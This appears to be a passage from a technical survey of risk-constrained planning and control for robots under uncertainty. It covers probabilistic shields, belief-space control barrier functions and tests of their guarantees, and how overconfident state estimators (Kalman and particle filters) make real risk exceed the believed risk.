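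*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) applies its constraint in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and observations by repeated simulation. Several earlier planners of this type satisfy their constraint only once the search has converged, which may take longer than the robot has. The new planner removes an action from the tree as soon as it violates the constraint. It also subtracts that action's contribution from the averages further up the tree, since a high-reward but forbidden action would otherwise make the choices leading to it look better than they are. It checks the belief before and after each observation. The user can stop the search at any time and get an action that is safe with respect to the tree built so far, but that tree does not include dangerous observations the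 search has not yet sampled.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

A planner chooses a whole policy, so it can calculate the risk of every branch. A shield receives one proposed action at a time, without information about what else the agent intends to do. Heck and colleagues prove that this makes a perfect shield impossible for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, even when the state is fully observed.

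Their proof uses a five-state model, which can be illustrated by a robot that enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe button and a harmful one, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. Pressing the harmful button only in room 1 carries a risk of exactly 50%, so that policy is acceptable, and so is pressing it only in room 2. Pressing it in both rooms carries a risk of 100%.

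Now the robot is in room 1 and reaches for the harmful button. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the first robot, whose policy was acceptable. If the shield allows it, it must block the harmful button in room 2 to keep the third robot within the limit, but that interferes with the second robot. So no shield can guarantee both strong safety, meaning that every agent stays within the limit, and strong permissiveness, meaning that the shield never blocks an agent already within the limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield achieves both. Since a perfectly observed state is a special case of a POMDP, the result also applies to shields on beliefs.

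Heck and colleagues offer three kinds of shield that give up part of what one would like:

| Shield | Assumption about situations that did not arise | Harmful button | Limit guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | The agent would have acted as safely as possible | Allowed in both rooms | No |
| Pessimistic | The agent would have acted as dangerously as possible | Blocked in both rooms | Yes |
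| Saturated | None: the shield fixes in advance what it allows where | Allowed in one room, for instance | Yes |

The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of the path that led to it. When the total would exceed the allowed amount, the shield permits only the safest actions. The pessimistic shield similarly tracks how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible agent, and permits risks only when that total is high enough. A shield is saturated if it can't allow any further policy without exceeding the limit on the probability of harm. There are usually many saturated shields, so the designer has to choose which agents to give more freedom.

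No general algorithm computes a saturated shield, but a program can approach one gradually. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through recorded choices and adds each one if the worst agent that the enlarged shield would permit still respects the limit. The program can do this with old logs or between runs of a working agent, but must not do it during a run, because it would then allow the harmful button in whichever room the robot happened to enter.

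In one test, an agent managing a device's power supply had a 47.9% risk of failure without a shield, well above the 1% limit. A threshold shield of the older type blocked nothing, so the risk stayed the same. The shield built between runs reduced it to 1% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77% that the classical zero-risk shield allowed. The gain was much larger in a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, where the share of allowed choices rose from 16% to 73%. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, that share hardly rose.

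These shields answered between 700 and 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield, and used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases, shields built from logs stopped becoming more permissive after around 40,000 construction steps. All this assumes that the designer has the full model and that the shield can observe the state. A version for beliefs would have to store histories of observations, and a given history would recur far less often than a given state.

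### Planners that learn the risk

Computing execution risk exactly takes too long in large models. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict it. The network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and produces three outputs: the expected reward, a suggested action and the probability of failure. It is trained on simulated runs, in which each belief is labeled "failure" if the run fails at that point or later. During operation, a tree search looks a few steps ahead and uses the network's predictions for the rest.

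The search combines the present risk p and the predicted future risk p′ as p + (1 − p)p′. This formula is the execution-risk recursion if p′ is the risk given that the present step was safe. Moss and colleagues instead derive it by assuming that present and future failures are independent, which can understate the risk, as in the example of the two bridges. They also multiply the future term by a discount factor, which lowers the estimate further if it is below one.

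The planner was tested on three problems, with 100 runs each. The table also gives results for a version that keeps the limit fixed, whereas the search in the full version adjusts the limit for each belief as it runs.

| Problem | Limit on failure | Failures, full version | Failures, fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a position with a noisy sensor | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% |
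| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The fixed limit probably causes so many more failures because the search gives every action over the limit a score of zero. If all actions are over the limit, they score the same, so the search doesn't favor the least dangerous one. The full version raises the limit until at least one action qualifies.

This also means that the user's limit isn't strict. The adjusted limit can rise above the user's limit but never falls below it. The adjusted limit rises whenever the estimated risk of the latest action exceeds it and falls slightly otherwise. If this process settles, a fixed share of the estimates will lie above the adjusted limit, but we can't infer from this how many runs will end in failure. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the test results, and 100 runs are few for testing a limit of 1%. Even with no failures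 in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

Zhitnikov and Indelman add that two things are unknown: how much the simulated training data differs from reality, and how large a network must be to predict the risk without error. Newer methods make this dependence on learned estimates explicit. *ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment and has a bound that holds throughout training. However, the bound is on expected cost, and it depends on the accuracy of a learned "backup critic", which estimates future costs.

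In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the planner learns everything from a fixed set of recordings, including how the world changes and which transitions lead to failure. At each step it compresses the current observation into an internal state, plans ahead from that state and carries out only the plan's first action. It requires that the system never fail, but it enforces this constraint in the learned model, not in the environment.

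*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) aims at a probability of success for the real robot, whose motion the planner models only approximately. This probability is an average over planning problems drawn from the same source. With a failure limit of 5%, the guarantee would still hold if the robot always crashed on one route out of 20 and always succeeded on the others.

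## How does a barrier function keep a belief inside a safe set?

A control barrier function only limits how fast the system may approach danger at the current instant, so a filter built on one can run hundreds of times a second. A planner that compares whole courses of action may be too slow for a drone already close to a wall. Engineers first developed these functions for systems with a known state, and the belief version keeps the same structure.

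### Slowing down before the boundary

Suppose a system moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state and u is the control, such as a commanded speed. The term f describes how the state changes by itself, and g describes the effect of the control. Let h(x) be a function that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some available control satisfies

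dh/dt ≥ −h

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. If the condition always holds, h(t) never drops below h(0)·e^(−t), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the drone with a wall at 2 metres, h = 2 − x. If u is the drone's speed, then dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ 2 − x. The drone may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is one metre from the wall, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. A designer who wants a faster approach can multiply h on the right-hand side by a constant greater than 1.

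The filter then looks for the allowed control that is closest to the proposed one, u_ref:

minimise |u − u_ref|² subject to (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −h(x)

This is a small quadratic program because the control is the only unknown and the constraint is linear in it. For the drone, the solution is the smaller of u_ref and 2 − x. At one metre from the wall, the filter leaves a command of 0.5 metres per second unchanged and cuts a command of 3 metres per second to 1 metre per second.

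If the pilot commands acceleration instead of speed, dh/dt doesn't depend on the command, so the filter has to use a similar condition on the second derivative of h. Either way, the guarantee holds only if the motors are strong enough to carry out a command that meets the condition.

### From a position to a belief

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, replaced the state with the mean and covariance of a Gaussian belief. Their barrier function is a quantile of the distance to danger. For the drone, this distance is 2 − x, which under the belief has mean 2 − m and standard deviation s. The drone has at least the following distance left with probability 1 − d:

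h = 2 − m − z·s

Here Φ(z) = 1 − d, as before. The value of h is non-negative exactly when the believed probability of a collision is at most d, so the safe set is the one that the Gaussian margin already gave. (The paper's drone example prints a plus sign before the last term, which would let the drone fly closer to the wall the less certain its position was. The paper's general formula has the correct minus sign.)

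Between measurements, the mean moves at the commanded speed, and random disturbances make the variance grow at some rate q:

dm/dt = u and d(s²)/dt = q, so ds/dt = q/(2s)

The barrier value therefore changes at the rate −u − z·q/(2s), and the condition dh/dt ≥ −h becomes

u ≤ (2 − m − z·s) − z·q/(2s)

With d = 5%, m = 1, s = 0.25 and q = 0.01 square metres per second, the drone may approach the wall at 0.56 metres per second. A filter that treated the mean as the true position would allow 1 metre per second. At the boundary, where m = 1.59, the drone must back away at about 3 centimetres per second, because the growing uncertainty about its position would otherwise raise the believed risk above the limit.

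Once the control is fixed, this evolution is deterministic, so the ordinary proof carries over and the belief stays in the safe set until the next measurement. The computation also stays small, because although the belief of a quadrotor with 12 state variables has 90 numbers, the quadratic program chooses only four thrusts. If the dynamics are nonlinear, an extended Kalman filter linearizes them around the mean, so the Gaussian belief is only approximate.

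### The jump at each measurement

A new measurement changes the belief instantly. It shrinks the standard deviation from s⁻ to s⁺, which raises h. It may also move the mean toward the wall, which lowers h:

h⁺ = h⁻ + z(s⁻ − s⁺) − (shift of the mean toward the wall)

Before the measurement arrives, the shift is Gaussian under the belief, with mean zero and variance (s⁻)² − (s⁺)². If the belief is right at the boundary, the measurement takes it out of the safe set with probability

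1 − Φ( z · √((s⁻ − s⁺)/(s⁻ + s⁺)) )

For a risk limit of 1%, this gives:

| Fall in s at the measurement | Probability of leaving the safe set |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 100% (perfect sensor) | 1% |

Vahs and colleagues also get 9% when s falls by half. A weak sensor takes the belief over the limit more often than a good one, but usually by less. When s falls by 10%, a shift of one standard deviation toward the wall raises the believed risk only from 1% to 1.8%. A perfect sensor that detects the drone inside the unsafe set raises the risk to 100%.

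Once the belief is outside the set, h is negative and the same condition forces h back toward zero. The believed risk exceeds the limit until h reaches zero. The 2023 method can make such exits rarer by keeping the belief inside a smaller set. In the 9% example, the drone has to keep its mean 1.27 metres from the wall, and reducing the probability of an exit to 1% takes another 47 centimetres. If a measurement leaves the belief between the smaller set and the original one, the 1% figure doesn't apply again until the belief returns to the smaller set.

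### Simulations and flights

In simulation, a wheeled robot had to drive past a round obstacle with a 1% limit on the believed risk. Each method had 100 runs.

| Method | Collisions | Computing time per control | Time to goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier with a bound on the estimation error | 3 | 0.8 ms | 4.0 s |
| Chance-constrained predictive control | 3 | 350 ms | 3.4 s |
| Belief barrier | 1 | 0.8 ms | 4.1 s |
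| Belief barrier with the smaller safe set | 0 | 1.7 ms | 4.2 s |

The collision counts are too small to rank the methods, but the difference in computing time is clear. Predictive control reached the goal sooner and with gentler commands because it plans ahead. It sometimes had to relax the constraint because it found no plan that satisfied it.

Vahs and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor through a U-shaped corridor. They added noise to its position measurements, with a standard deviation of 8, 20 or 15 centimetres depending on the part of the corridor, and varied how often measurements arrived. With a 5% risk limit, all 20 flights with the belief barrier avoided collisions, while flights with an ordinary barrier violated the safety requirement. Zero collisions in 20 flights is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The belief barrier also made the drone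 stop in front of an obstacle and then move slowly around it, which took about 5 to 10 seconds. A filter that accounts only for the present instant can get stuck like this.

In another experiment, the drone measured only its speed, so its position became steadily less certain. A fan blew on it, and a person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box-shaped safe region. The filter kept it inside and moved it toward the middle of the box as the uncertainty grew. But if the walls are 2 metres apart and the drone must stay 1.64 standard deviations from each, no position is acceptable once s exceeds 61 centimetres.

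### Beliefs made of particles

*Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) handles beliefs with more than one peak by defining the barrier on particles. It also replaces the quantile with the average over the worst outcomes, such as the mean distance to danger in the worst 5% of cases. This average is stricter than the quantile, since for a Gaussian and a 5% limit it requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.64.

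A tail average estimated from particles can overestimate the true one. In the test, it did so every time with 100 particles and about half the time with 5,000. The filter therefore uses a statistical lower bound, which moves a little probability from the sampled values to the worst possible value (3.9% with 1,000 particles and 95% confidence). The bound never overestimated the true value in the test, but it requires a finite worst value, which a Gaussian-distributed distance to a wall does not have.

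In 100 simulated runs, the robot's starting belief had two separate peaks. A filter that used only the mean caused 46 collisions, and one that used only the most likely particle caused 42. The new filter caused two when it averaged over the worst 20% and none when it averaged over the worst 5%. A simpler filter that drew a large ball around the mean also caused none. Vahs and Tumova call it overly conservative because it kept the robot more than twice as far away as their 20% version did. However, it kept the robot only 43% further away than their 5% version, which also caused no collisions.

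They also tested the filter on a mobile robot whose lidar had failed, so it had to estimate its position from its wheels. The estimated position moved away from a forbidden area as the uncertainty grew. They had no independent measurement of the robot's position, so this test can't show how far the robot really was from the area.

### Noise that depends on the state

The Gaussian version assumes that the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, but a camera with a neural network may be more accurate in some places than in others. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) models an error that grows in proportion to the reading and uses a generalised Kalman filter that accounts for it.

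In their simulations, the sensor read about 10% too high on average, and the ordinary Kalman filter did not correct for this. On a line with a limit at 5, the robot with the ordinary filter never got past 4.64, because the filter placed it further along than it was. The robot with the generalised filter reached 4.96. Both robots stayed within the limit, but the one with the ordinary filter did so only because the error happened to be an overestimate. If the sensor had read 10% too low, an estimate of 5 would have meant a true position of about 5.6.

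In a harder test, a vehicle had to follow a winding path with a measurement only every ten seconds. About 14% of runs failed with the ordinary filter, and none failed with the generalised one. The ordinary filter had ten times the tracking error but reported less than half the variance on average. Because a belief barrier's margin depends on the reported variance, the margin was smaller with the ordinary filter, even though its estimate was worse. The generalised filter had the correct noise model, including the average error, so the test doesn't show how well it would work with a wrong one.

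### An unknown number of moving objects

A robot may also have to avoid objects whose number it doesn't know. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, use a belief in which the number of objects in any region follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of objects in the danger zone is Λ, the probability that the zone is empty is e^(−Λ). A risk limit d therefore requires

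Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − d))

For d = 5%, the expected number of objects in the danger zone may be at most 0.0513. If 3,000 particles together represent four expected objects, each particle represents 0.00133 of an object, so up to 38 particles may lie in the zone. The barrier condition prevents the remaining particles from entering it.

A measurement can reveal a new object inside the danger zone, and no control can prevent this. Han and colleagues therefore enforce a stricter risk limit between measurements, such as 1% instead of 5%. The next measurement can then raise the expected number of objects in the danger zone by up to 0.041 before the risk exceeds 5%. To have the same margin at the following measurement, the robot must get back under 1% before it arrives. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their controller doesn't enforce this.

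In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects in view. It kept all four in view in all 100 runs with a 1% limit, and lost at least one in five runs with a 20% limit. Filters that reduced each object to a single estimated position failed in 49 and 31 runs. In three obstacle courses with a 5% limit, collisions occurred in 1%, 0% and 0% of runs with the belief barrier, and in 19%, 24% and 64% with an ordinary barrier. The ordinary barrier ignored the obstacles' speeds, so part of the improvement comes from predicting motion.

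An underwater robot with a sonar avoided fixed and moving obstacles in a tank, even when a person steered it toward them. Throughout these tests, the researchers let the program violate the barrier condition at a high penalty so that it would always produce a control in time. The formal guarantee therefore didn't cover the tests, although the robot's success supports the method in practice.

### A guarantee for a whole run

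All these filters limit the risk at each instant. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend the guarantee to a whole run for a robot that must reach a goal and avoid danger. Their system has three layers. A simple controller steers the mean of the belief toward the goal, a second layer changes that controller's commands so that the robot gathers information, and a belief barrier corrects any unsafe commands.

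The second layer uses a function that measures how far the belief is from locating the robot precisely. Of the commands expected to lower this function, it picks the one closest to the first controller's command. Vahs and colleagues train the function by reinforcement learning. The function depends on the map but not on the task, so they could reuse it for new goals without retraining.

The barrier layer represents the belief by N particles and works in three steps.

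First, it records the lowest barrier value each particle has reached since the last measurement. Suppose 1% of the particles are in danger at any moment, but a different 1% each time. Checking each moment separately would always give a risk of 1%, even if half of the particles had been in danger at some point. The running minimum counts every particle that has been in danger since the last measurement.

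Second, it decides how many particles must stay safe. If the particles and the robot's true path are independent draws from the same distribution, the true path is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 paths. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, applied to particles instead of past errors. With a risk limit c for the interval, the layer therefore picks the

p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − c)⌉

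particles with the highest running minimum. With 1,000 particles and c = 1%, p is 991.

Third, it solves a quadratic program with a barrier condition for each of the p particles. If the program has a solution throughout the interval, all p particles stay safe, and the true path is safe with probability at least 1 − c.

The proof assumes that the control does not depend on the particles, but the program chose the control to keep those same particles safe. With two control inputs and thousands of particles, this probably matters little. The proof also requires the particles to be independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true after a particle filter has copied some and deleted others.

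For a run with M measurements, Vahs and colleagues multiply the guarantees and get a probability of at least (1 − c)^M. To limit the risk of the whole run to d, the designer needs

(1 − c)^M = 1 − d, so c = 1 − (1 − d)^(1/M)

The paper prints c = 1 − d^(1/M) instead. For d = 5% and M = 100, that gives c = 2.95%, and the product then guarantees safety with a probability of only 5%, not 95%. The correct value of c is about 0.05%. The conformal step requires at least (1 − c)/c particles, or about 1,950 here. Every particle must stay safe if only that minimum is used, but three may enter the unsafe set if there are 8,000.

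The multiplication also assumes that having been safe so far doesn't make the next interval more dangerous, and the two bridges in the previous section show how this can fail. The union bound doesn't need that assumption, and its requirement is only slightly stricter: c = d/M, or exactly 0.05%, which takes about 2,000 particles.

### Results against POMDP solvers

Vahs and colleagues compared the system with two tree-search solvers in 100 simulated runs per task. In the first task, a robot on a line must find a goal in the middle, but its sensor is most accurate next to the unsafe area. In the second, a robot moving in two dimensions measures only its distance to an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout. For the first task, the table shows each solver's results at the more successful of two time steps.

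| Method | Line: success | Line: safe | Antenna: success | Antenna: safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPOMCPOW solver | 47% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| CPFT-DPW solver | 56% | 79% | 0% | 99% |
| Layers without the barrier | 3% | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Layers without information gathering | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| All three layers | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The rows with a missing layer are the most informative. The barrier keeps the robot safe but can leave it stuck, while information gathering without the barrier leads it into danger. The comparison with the solvers is less fair, because the solvers limit the expected cost of a run rather than the probability of harm. Vahs and colleagues gave the solvers a reward and a cost based on distances, and kept the settings from an earlier study.

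In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. It had to accept a 10% risk per interval, because a stricter limit would have kept it at its starting position. For the longest possible run of 50 measurements, the product of the per-interval probabilities guarantees only a 0.5% chance of staying safe. With most of the cautious settings, however, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs. When the designers let it postpone information gathering, its average path shortened from about 7 metres to 4, but the share of safe runs fell to 88%.

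Information gathering and safety can also conflict. In one run, the first controller steered toward the goal, but that route would have taken much of the belief through the unsafe area, so the barrier held the robot in place. The designers added a rule that switches to the most informative direction after a second without progress. The rule got the robot moving again but isn't guaranteed to work in every case.

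In a hardware test, a floating platform built to imitate a spacecraft used the same method to find its repair station after a simulated camera failure. It detected impacts with the walls and received noisy speed measurements from an external tracking system. The barrier layer ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again to confirm its position.

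### Can a measurement make a safe belief unsafe?

The guarantee for a run also assumes that a measurement never moves a safe belief out of the safe set. Vahs and Tumova made the same assumption for their particle filter. They called a violation highly unlikely and gave the example of a measurement after which copies of the worst particle replace all the others. Vahs and colleagues report no violations in their 2026 tests.

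The assumption conflicts with Bayes' rule, which requires the believed risk after a measurement, averaged over all possible measurements, to equal the believed risk before it. If a robot is in danger with probability 1%, a perfect sensor will detect the danger 1% of the time, and the believed risk will then jump to 100%. A weaker sensor causes smaller jumps, but if the believed risk is exactly at the limit, any sensor that provides information about the danger must sometimes raise it above the limit.

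A single reading can push a particle belief over its limit. With 8,000 particles and a 1% limit on the share in danger, 79 particles can be in danger without exceeding the limit. If a reading is ten times as likely from those positions as from the others, resampling raises their share to about 9%. If no particle is in danger, resampling can't create one that is, so the assumption holds for the particles. But the true position may still be in danger, in which case the reading fits none of the particles well and the filter continues with a wrong belief.

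A violation isn't always harmful. When a perfect sensor reveals an accident, that accident already counts toward the risk of the previous interval. In the other 99% of cases, the robot learns that it is safe and can continue. An ambiguous reading that raises the believed risk to 9% is worse. The robot is probably still safe, but the barrier layer can no longer find enough safe particles, and the theorem doesn't cover the next interval. If every such case counts as an accident, a 1% chance of one at each measurement makes the bound for 100 measurements worthless.

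One repair would be to remove the particles that are already in danger, as the execution-risk recursion does, and guarantee safety only for the rest, though a single control would still have to keep all of those safe. Another is to keep the risk well below the limit d before each measurement. If the risk before a measurement is r, the probability that the measurement raises it above d is at most r/d, because the risk after the measurement must average r. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% with d = 5%, the robot must keep its believed risk at or below 0.05%. This works for any shape of belief, but it restricts the robot heavily and, like the smaller safe set, relies on a correct belief.

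An older method makes no assumption about which measurements arrive. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, treat the belief in a discrete POMDP as a system that each action updates in its own way, with the observation as an outside input. They look for a barrier certificate, which is a function B of time and belief with three properties:

- B is negative for every possible initial belief.
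- B is positive for every belief at time τ that gives the unsafe states a probability above the limit.
- B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the action and whatever the observation.

If such a barrier function exists, the belief can't be over the limit at time τ. Bayes' rule is a ratio of linear functions of the belief, so a program can search for a polynomial B with standard methods. The certificate verifies a model in advance and doesn't correct actions during operation. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version for a fixed policy, which only has to consider the actions the policy takes.

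Because the third property must hold for every observation, an informative sensor can make a certificate impossible. If "blocked" is the unsafe state in the blocked-passage example, its probability rises from 20% to 24% during the step because a clear passage may become blocked. A reading of "blocked" then raises it to 74%, so no certificate exists for a limit of 50%, even over one step. The drone would get that reading only 29% of the time, but the property must hold however unlikely the observation is.

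## What does low risk under a belief say about risk in the world?

The filters described so far keep the believed risk below a limit. If the belief is correct, this also keeps the real risk below the limit, and the proof takes one line. Let h be a history of actions and observations, b_h the belief after that history, and U the unsafe set. A correct belief is the true posterior, so b_h(U) = Pr(x ∈ U | h). Averaging over all histories gives

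Σ_h Pr(h) · b_h(U) = Σ_h Pr(h) · Pr(x ∈ U | h) = Pr(x ∈ U)

The average believed risk therefore equals the real probability of being in the unsafe set. If the believed risk is at most d after every history, the real probability is also at most d. The same argument applies to execution risk, the probability of harm at any point during a run.

In the blocked-passage example, the believed risk after the reading is either 3.4% or 74%. The average is 0.708 × 3.4% + 0.292 × 74%, or 24%, the same as before the reading. The believed risk also equals the crash rate for each history separately, so if a filter lets the drone fly only after a "clear" reading, 3.4% of those flights end in a crash.

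### What the proof assumes

The belief is the true posterior only if four things are right:

- **Dynamics:** T gives the real probability of every move, including the effect of disturbances such as wind.
- **Sensor model:** O gives the real error rates, and any errors that the model treats as independent really are independent.
- **Prior:** The starting belief matches how often each starting state occurs.
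- **Update:** The program applies Bayes' rule exactly. A finite set of particles doesn't achieve this, and neither does a Gaussian fitted to a belief of another shape.

Whoever chooses the actions must also have no information about the state beyond what is in the history. If a pilot can see the wall and tries to hit it, the pilot's commands contain information about the drone's position, and an update that ignores this information doesn't give the true posterior.

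In their 2023 paper on belief barriers, Vahs and colleagues leave the mismatch between the modelled and true belief to future work, so their theorems bound only the risk calculated from the modelled belief.

### How far apart the two risks can be

Let p be the true posterior and b the system's belief after the same history. The total variation distance between them is

TV(p, b) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − b(s)|

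This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and b give to any set of states. The unsafe set is one such set, so

p(U) ≤ b(U) + TV(p, b)

The real risk is at most the believed risk plus the total variation distance between the belief used and the correct belief. When the drone's camera erred 30% of the time instead of 10%, the real risk was 11.9% and the believed risk was 3.4%. The beliefs computed with these two error rates are 8.5 percentage points apart in total variation distance, so the real risk equals the bound in this case.

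With a strict limit, the bound requires a very accurate belief. If the limit is 0.001 and the designer wants to be sure that the real risk is at most 0.002, the distance can be at most 0.001. For a Gaussian belief with s = 0.5 metres, the mean can then be off by only about 1.3 millimetres, even if s is exactly right. If the mean is exactly right, s has to be accurate to about 0.2%.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. For a drone at its 0.1% margin, if the real standard deviation is 10% larger than s, the distance is 4.6%, so the bound allows a real risk of up to 4.7%. The real risk is only 0.25%. The bound is so much higher because it covers the worst case, in which all the probability missing from the belief lies in the unsafe set.

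A limit on the ratio of p to b would be more useful for rare events. If p gives each unsafe state at most r times the probability that b does, the real risk is at most r times the believed risk. But if a Gaussian belief is too narrow, this ratio grows without limit as distance from the mean increases, so no such r exists for the drone.

### The drone at its margin

The Gaussian margin stops the drone at m = 2 − z·s, where the believed risk equals the limit. Suppose that its position errors are really Gaussian around m with standard deviation k·s. The wall is then only z/k real standard deviations away, and the real risk is

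1 − Φ(z/k)

| Limit on believed risk | Real risk, k = 1.5 | Real risk, k = 2 | Real risk, k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 15% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 12% | 22% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

The stricter the limit, the larger the factor by which the real risk exceeds it. With k = 2, the real risk is 61 times the limit at 0.1% but only 2.6 times the limit at 10%. Tightening the limit is therefore a poor way to compensate. To get a real risk of 0.1% with k = 2, the designer would have to set a limit of about 3 in 10 billion.

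These figures apply at the margin, and the risk is lower further from the wall. But an agent whose goal lies close to the wall may spend much of its time at the margin.

A biased mean can be worse. Suppose s is right for the random part of the error, but the drone is always β metres closer to the wall than the mean indicates. The real risk at the margin is then 1 − Φ(z − β/s). For a limit of 0.1% and a bias of 20 centimetres:

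| s | Distance from the mean to the wall | Real risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cm | 155 cm | 0.4% |
| 20 cm | 62 cm | 1.8% |
| 10 cm | 31 cm | 14% |
| 5 cm | 15 cm | 82% |

The believed risk is 0.1% in every row. More readings reduce s but not the bias, so the filter lets the drone get closer to the wall and the real risk rises. In the last row the margin is smaller than the bias, so the drone has probably hit the wall.

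### Measuring overconfidence

The standard measure is the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

Here e is the difference between the true state and the estimate, and P is the covariance that the estimator reports. For a drone on a line, the NEES is ((x − m)/s)². If the belief is a correct Gaussian, the NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with average n, the number of state variables. If the real standard deviation is k times the reported one in every direction, the average is k²·n. The square root of the average NEES divided by n therefore estimates the factor k in the drone example.

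Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The designer simulates many runs, averages the NEES at each time step and checks whether the average lies within the range expected by chance. An average above the range means the estimator is overconfident. The test requires the true state, so it works only in simulation or with an external reference system.

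### Why estimators become overconfident

A Kalman filter's noise levels may be set too low. Laboratory tests may not give the right settings because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a change in temperature can alter the bias of an inertial sensor. *CANMOT* (2026) examines trackers that estimate the motion of objects around a self-driving car. Several had an average NEES of 40 to 50, whereas a consistent tracker would average 9. Tuning the assumed randomness of motion separately for each class of object reduced this to 20.4.

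In the winding-path test of Walia and colleagues, the 14% failure rate with the wrong noise model occurred even though the belief barrier's risk level was 0.1%. (The risk level applies at each instant and the failure rate to whole runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

**Linearisation.** The extended Kalman filter replaces each curve in the model with its tangent at the current estimate. *Affine EKF* (Song, Zhao and Huang, 2024) studies the effect on robots that build a map while locating themselves in it, a task known as SLAM. Such a robot measures landmarks only relative to itself. Turning the robot and the whole map together would change none of its readings, so they cannot reveal its absolute heading. But the filter computes its tangents at estimates that keep changing, and the inconsistencies between these tangents act like a measurement of the heading, shrinking the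 covariance even though the robot has gained no information about the heading.

Julier and Uhlmann discovered this problem, which occurs even when the vehicle stands still. Bailey and colleagues later found that more accurate approximations don't fundamentally prevent it, but computing the tangents at the true state does. Song and colleagues change the coordinates in which the filter linearises. In the setting where the ordinary filter did worst, its NEES for landmark positions averaged 4.1 times the consistent value over 50 simulated runs, compared with 1.1 times for the new filter. *T-ESKF* (2025) reports a similar result for navigation with a camera and an inertial sensor. In 1,000 simulated runs, the standard filter was the only one whose average NEES did not approach the consistent value.

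A more precise sensor can make the problem worse, because the filter assumes less noise while the linearisation error remains. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) tests filters on battery and navigation problems and finds several published filters badly overconfident when measurement noise is low. One had a normalised estimation error squared (NEES) between 1,300 and 4,100 times the value expected of a consistent filter.

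**Too few particles.** After several updates, a few particles usually carry almost all the weight. *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) gives the usual measure of this, the effective sample size:

N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If one of 1,000 particles has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size, N_eff, is about 4. Resampling then makes about 500 copies of that particle. Sansoni and Tosetti (*The SLAM Confidence Trap*, 2026) describe how repeated resampling can reduce the particles to a single hypothesis, which they consider the particle filter's equivalent of an overconfident covariance. N_eff doesn't reveal this collapse. All weights are equal right after resampling, so N_eff is 1,000 even if all the particles are identical.

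**Correlated errors counted as independent.** Suppose n readings each have an independent error with standard deviation σ, and all share another error with standard deviation τ. The variance of their average is τ² + σ²/n, but a filter that treats the readings as independent computes σ²/n. With 100 readings, σ = 50 centimetres and τ = 10 centimetres, the filter computes a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, when the true value is about 11. More readings bring the computed value towards zero, but the true value stays above 10 centimetres.

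Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, found extreme overconfidence in four programs that estimate a vehicle's position from laser scans. On one track, one of the programs, Fast-LIO2, matched about 5,700 points per scan to a map and treated each as an independent measurement with a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres. Together, the points gave a standard deviation of about 0.7 millimetres in each direction, but the estimated positions were accurate only to 6 centimetres. The points' errors are not independent, because the largest ones, such as those from faulty calibration or drift in the map, shift all the points of a scan together.

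On 12 tracks with distinctive surroundings, the region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a program reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its position estimate was off by kilometres. The reported covariance depended on the settings and the number of matched points, not on how well those points fitted the map.

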